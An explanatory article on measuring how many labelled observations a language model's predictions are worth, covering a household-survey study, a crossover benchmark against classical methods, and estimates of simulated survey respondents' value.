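Suppose a language model predicts whether households own a car, and is wrong about 25% of them. The table shows how often an algorithm is wrong after training on different numbers of households. All of these figures are invented.

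| Households in the training data | Algorithm's error |
|---|---|
| 25 | 37% |
| 50 | 29% |
| 100 | 25% |
| 200 | 23% |
| 400 | 22% |

The algorithm matches the model's error at 100 households, so the model's knowledge is worth 100 observations. If a better prompt cut the model's error to 22%, N* would be 400, because the algorithm improves slowly by that point. The algorithm's error levels off at 21%, so it could not match a model with an error of 20% however much data it had, and N* would be infinite. An N* of 1 means that the model predicts no better than an algorithm that has seen a single case.

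To estimate e_N, Gao and colleagues divide a survey into blocks of N respondents, train the algorithm on one block and test it on everyone else. They repeat this for every block and average the errors. They also compute a 95% confidence lower bound for N*. Starting with the smallest training size, they test whether the algorithm is significantly worse than the language model, and they increase the size until the difference could be due to chance. The bound comes from that size.

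The bound is valid only if more data never makes the algorithm worse on average, which is usually but not always true. In *Scaling Laws for Classical Machine Learning on Tabular Data* (Ding, 2026), the error of a ridge regression on California house prices rose for a while as the training data grew. That study kept the penalty strength fixed, whereas Gao and colleagues retuned their algorithms at each training size, which makes such a rise less likely.

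### Four questions about American households

Gao and colleagues applied the measure to the 2021 wave of the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, which has followed American families since 1968. They gave the model a persona for each respondent, like that of the man in Tennessee, and had it answer as that person. The four outcomes were hourly wage, homeownership, drinking and smoking.

The main results come from ChatGPT-4, a closed model that the researchers used through OpenAI's programming interface, although the paper's introduction describes the models as open-source. The model's training cutoff was April 2023, before the survey data came out in October 2024. The researchers also compared two open Llama 3 models with algorithms trained on 800 respondents, and found that all the language models performed about the same.

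The table gives ChatGPT-4's error and the lower bounds for its equivalent sample size. The linear method is the Lasso for wages and a similarly penalised logistic regression for the other outcomes.

| Outcome | ChatGPT-4's error | Bound against the linear method | Bound against a random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly wage | 12.50 (RMSE) | 20 | 17 |
| Homeownership | 24% wrong | 676 | 590 |
| Drinking | 40% wrong | 59 | 41 |
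| Smoking | 23% wrong | 1 | 1 |

The introduction reports approximately 20 observations for wages and 600 for homeownership. These figures match the lower bounds, so it is safer to read them as "at least 20" and "at least 600". The method sets no upper limit, so it is better at showing that a model's knowledge is useful than at showing that it is useless. For smoking, the researchers conclude that ChatGPT-4 has essentially no predictive value, but a lower bound of 1 would also fit a true value of 10.

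### Why the outcomes differ

ChatGPT-4 was wrong about equally often on homeownership and smoking, yet its predictions were worth at least 590 respondents for homeownership and possibly only one for smoking. The difference comes from how hard each outcome is for the algorithms to predict. Suppose that 13% of respondents smoke. An algorithm that has seen one respondent predicts that person's answer for everybody, and on average it will be wrong 2 × 0.13 × 0.87 = 23% of the time. With a few more respondents, it will usually predict that nobody smokes, which is wrong only 13% of the time. A few observations are enough to learn that an outcome is rare, and a model that tries to pick out the smokers can easily do worse.

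The prompt asked ChatGPT-4 to speak as the persona, which may have encouraged it to answer "yes" for personas that fit the image of a smoker. The best prediction for a rare habit is nearly always "no", even for those personas. Gao and colleagues repeated the comparison with 800 respondents, using scores that give the rare answer more weight, and found similar differences between outcomes, so the choice of error measure does not fully explain them.

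Homeownership is more evenly split, and it depends on things people write about a lot, such as age, marriage and children. A model can learn these patterns from text, but the algorithm must find them among many columns for occupation, state and religion, which takes data from hundreds of respondents.

Wages are harder for a language model to predict because it has to get the dollar level right as well as rank workers correctly. Ma and colleagues found that models given only variable names did worse than simply predicting the average, and that a few examples fixed this. ChatGPT-4 may have ranked workers sensibly but missed the general level of pay, which a Lasso learns from 20 workers. Gao and colleagues did not test this explanation, but one could by adjusting the model's predictions to a few real wages and measuring N* again.

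The algorithms may also have had more information than ChatGPT-4, because they could use the other outcomes as predictors, for example drinking when predicting smoking. The sample persona in the paper mentions none of these outcomes. If the actual prompts also left them out, the comparison underrated ChatGPT-4.

### What the number leaves out

Gao and colleagues stress that an equivalent sample size is specific to one combination of model, prompt, task and comparison algorithm. In the car example, a comparison algorithm that needed half as much data would cut N* from 100 to 50 without any change in the language model. They therefore recommend comparing against algorithms that suit the task well.

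The number also does not show where the knowledge came from. ChatGPT-4 is unlikely to have memorised the 2021 answers, given the release date and the need to register for access. But it could have read research on the earlier waves, or published homeownership rates by age and marital status. A value of 600 for American households could come from remembering such tables or from a more general understanding of who buys homes, and only the general understanding would help much in a country with few published figures.

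Adding a model worth 600 observations to 100 real ones does not necessarily give the accuracy of 700 observations. If the model and the data contain the same information, the combination may be hardly better than the model alone. In Zou and Liu's tests of regression priors, the gains also shrank as the real sample grew.

The researchers also define the measure for the effect of a treatment, such as how Medicaid, the public health insurance programme, changes a person's number of doctor's visits. Nobody can observe the same person with and without insurance, so predictions can't be scored against the true effect. The researchers instead use a substitute outcome that equals the effect on average. In a trial that gives insurance to half the participants at random, it is twice the number of visits for people with insurance and minus twice the number for those without. They describe this extension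 but don't apply it to data. The extension would suit elicited priors, which are also guesses about effects.

### A crossover benchmark for small models

Ding (2026), in *Is It Still Worth Training a Classical Model*, measured much the same quantity on 18 public tables, under the name "labelled-data crossover". In a university course, 126 students each ran three of the tables through two small OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-4.1 mini. They tried eight combinations of model, wording and number of examples. Ding then compared the models' errors with curves for conventional methods from the companion study, which describe the error after training on N rows as

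error(N) = a × N^(−b) + c

Here c is the error that remains however much data there is, and b sets how fast the rest disappears. Setting this equal to the language model's error gives

N* = (a / (e_LLM − c))^(1/b)

The curve in the car example has a = 4, b = 1 and c = 0.21, so N* = 4/0.04 = 100. Real curves usually fall more slowly. The median b in the companion study was about 0.5, so halving the part of the error above c takes four times as much data. As a result, a small mistake in measuring the language model's error can change N* a great deal.

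For each table, Ding picked the best of the eight combinations after seeing the results, which favours the language models. Even so, the conventional method overtook them with the available labels in 86% of the 70 pairs of table and method. In 40% of the pairs, it was already ahead at the smallest training size. Where it overtook them between the smallest and the full training set, it needed a median of about 6% of the full set to do so.

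The same percentage can mean very different numbers of labels. The tables range from 303 to 53,940 rows, so 6% of the training set is about 14 rows for the smallest and more than 2,500 for the largest. The smallest training size, 1% of the set, ranges from about 2 rows to about 430. A model that loses at that size might still be worth 100 or more labels on a big table. The benchmark is consistent with the figure of 600 for homeownership, and its advice to collect a few hundred labels is more cautious than "6%" suggests.

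Most of the language models' wins also came against weak comparison methods. Boosted trees overtook the language models on every table except an artificial one about staff leaving a company. The Lasso was among the methods that never caught up on some tables, but with its fixed settings it often failed to learn anything. An equivalent sample size can therefore be infinite because the comparison method was weak.

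The main limitation is that GPT-4.1 nano and mini are cheap models from 2025, far weaker than today's best. On numerical outcomes, nano's typical error was slightly larger than that of always predicting the average, while mini's was about a third lower. Some students also tried the full GPT-4.1, which beat both in 85–90% of comparisons. Ding expects frontier models to move the crossover to larger samples.

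Prompting affected the results, though less than the choice of model did. Putting five examples in the prompt reduced the error, but adding more barely helped. Asking for a probability instead of a yes or no raised the AUC by a median of 0.04 on ten tables, so the main results somewhat understate the models' performance.

Familiar data may have had the opposite effect. All 18 tables are probably in the models' training text. When Ding replaced exact numbers with their rank on a scale from 0 to 9, the language model fell towards chance on the tables where it had done well, but a logistic regression trained on the same ranks lost little. The language model may have been recognising the tables, or it may need real units to tell a high blood pressure from a normal one. Either way, the crossover could come sooner on an unfamiliar table with unclear units.

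A language model's knowledge is worth fewer labelled rows when the comparison is with a stronger model. Grushina and colleagues compared language models given no examples with a recent version of TabPFN. The mid-sized language models came close to TabPFN given 16 labelled rows, but only on simpler tables. On eight industrial tables with columns of free text, such as product reviews or job descriptions, they beat TabPFN.

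### Counting survey respondents

Neither study tested a frontier model on predictions about individuals. The nearest evidence concerns an easier task, which is estimating what share of a population will give each answer to a survey question. Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, say that a model is worth r respondents if its squared error, averaged over many questions, equals that of a random sample of r people:

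r = V / G

G is the model's average squared error, summed over the answer options, and V is the variance of a single person's answer. If 60% of people say yes and 40% say no, V is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48. A model that misses both shares by 10 points has a G of 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02, so it is worth 0.48 / 0.02 = 24 respondents.

On 961 questions from older surveys, 16 models were worth between 6 and 23 respondents, with GPT-6 Astra at 21 and Claude Fable 5.2 at 23. On 250 poll questions from October and November 2026, after the models' training, the range was 7 to 49. The newer polls came mainly from the United States and Western Europe, where every model did better. On three collections covering mostly other parts of the world, even the best model was worth only 13 to 17 respondents.

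Claude Fable 5.2 was worth 345 respondents on 21 questions from the General Social Survey, a widely cited American study, but no more than 79 on any other survey programme. Bang and colleagues suspect memorisation, and the gap between these figures is itself a hint of contamination.

The figure also depends on how "worth" is defined. Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, count how many simulated answers a researcher can use before the confidence interval becomes too narrow to contain the truth reliably. By this measure, GPT-4o was worth about 58 respondents on questions of American opinion, while all eight models they tested were worth about 20 or fewer on school mathematics. This does not show that GPT-4o is better than Claude Fable 5.2, because the two studies asked different questions and Huang and colleagues' formula typically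 gave a little over half of r when Bang and colleagues applied it to their own models.

Unlike an equivalent sample size, r can be added to the number of real respondents. If the researcher weights the two sources correctly, combining n respondents with a model worth r gives an estimate as accurate as one from n + r respondents. Adding more models helps much less, because they make similar mistakes. All 16 together were worth 25 respondents, compared with 23 for the best one alone.

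Adding real answers raised the value of a model's knowledge far more. Without any data, Claude Fable 5.2's estimates for groups such as young voters were worth answers from 27 members of the group. Its errors for a group resembled its errors for the whole population, so a researcher can cancel much of the error by adding the difference it predicts between the two to a real poll of the population. For example, if the model estimates that 40% of all adults and 50% of young adults support a policy, and a poll finds 46% support overall, the corrected estimate for young adults is 56%. This correction raised the model's worth to 116 group members, and putting the poll result in its prompt raised it to 163. The poll result alone, used as the estimate for every group, was worth 15.
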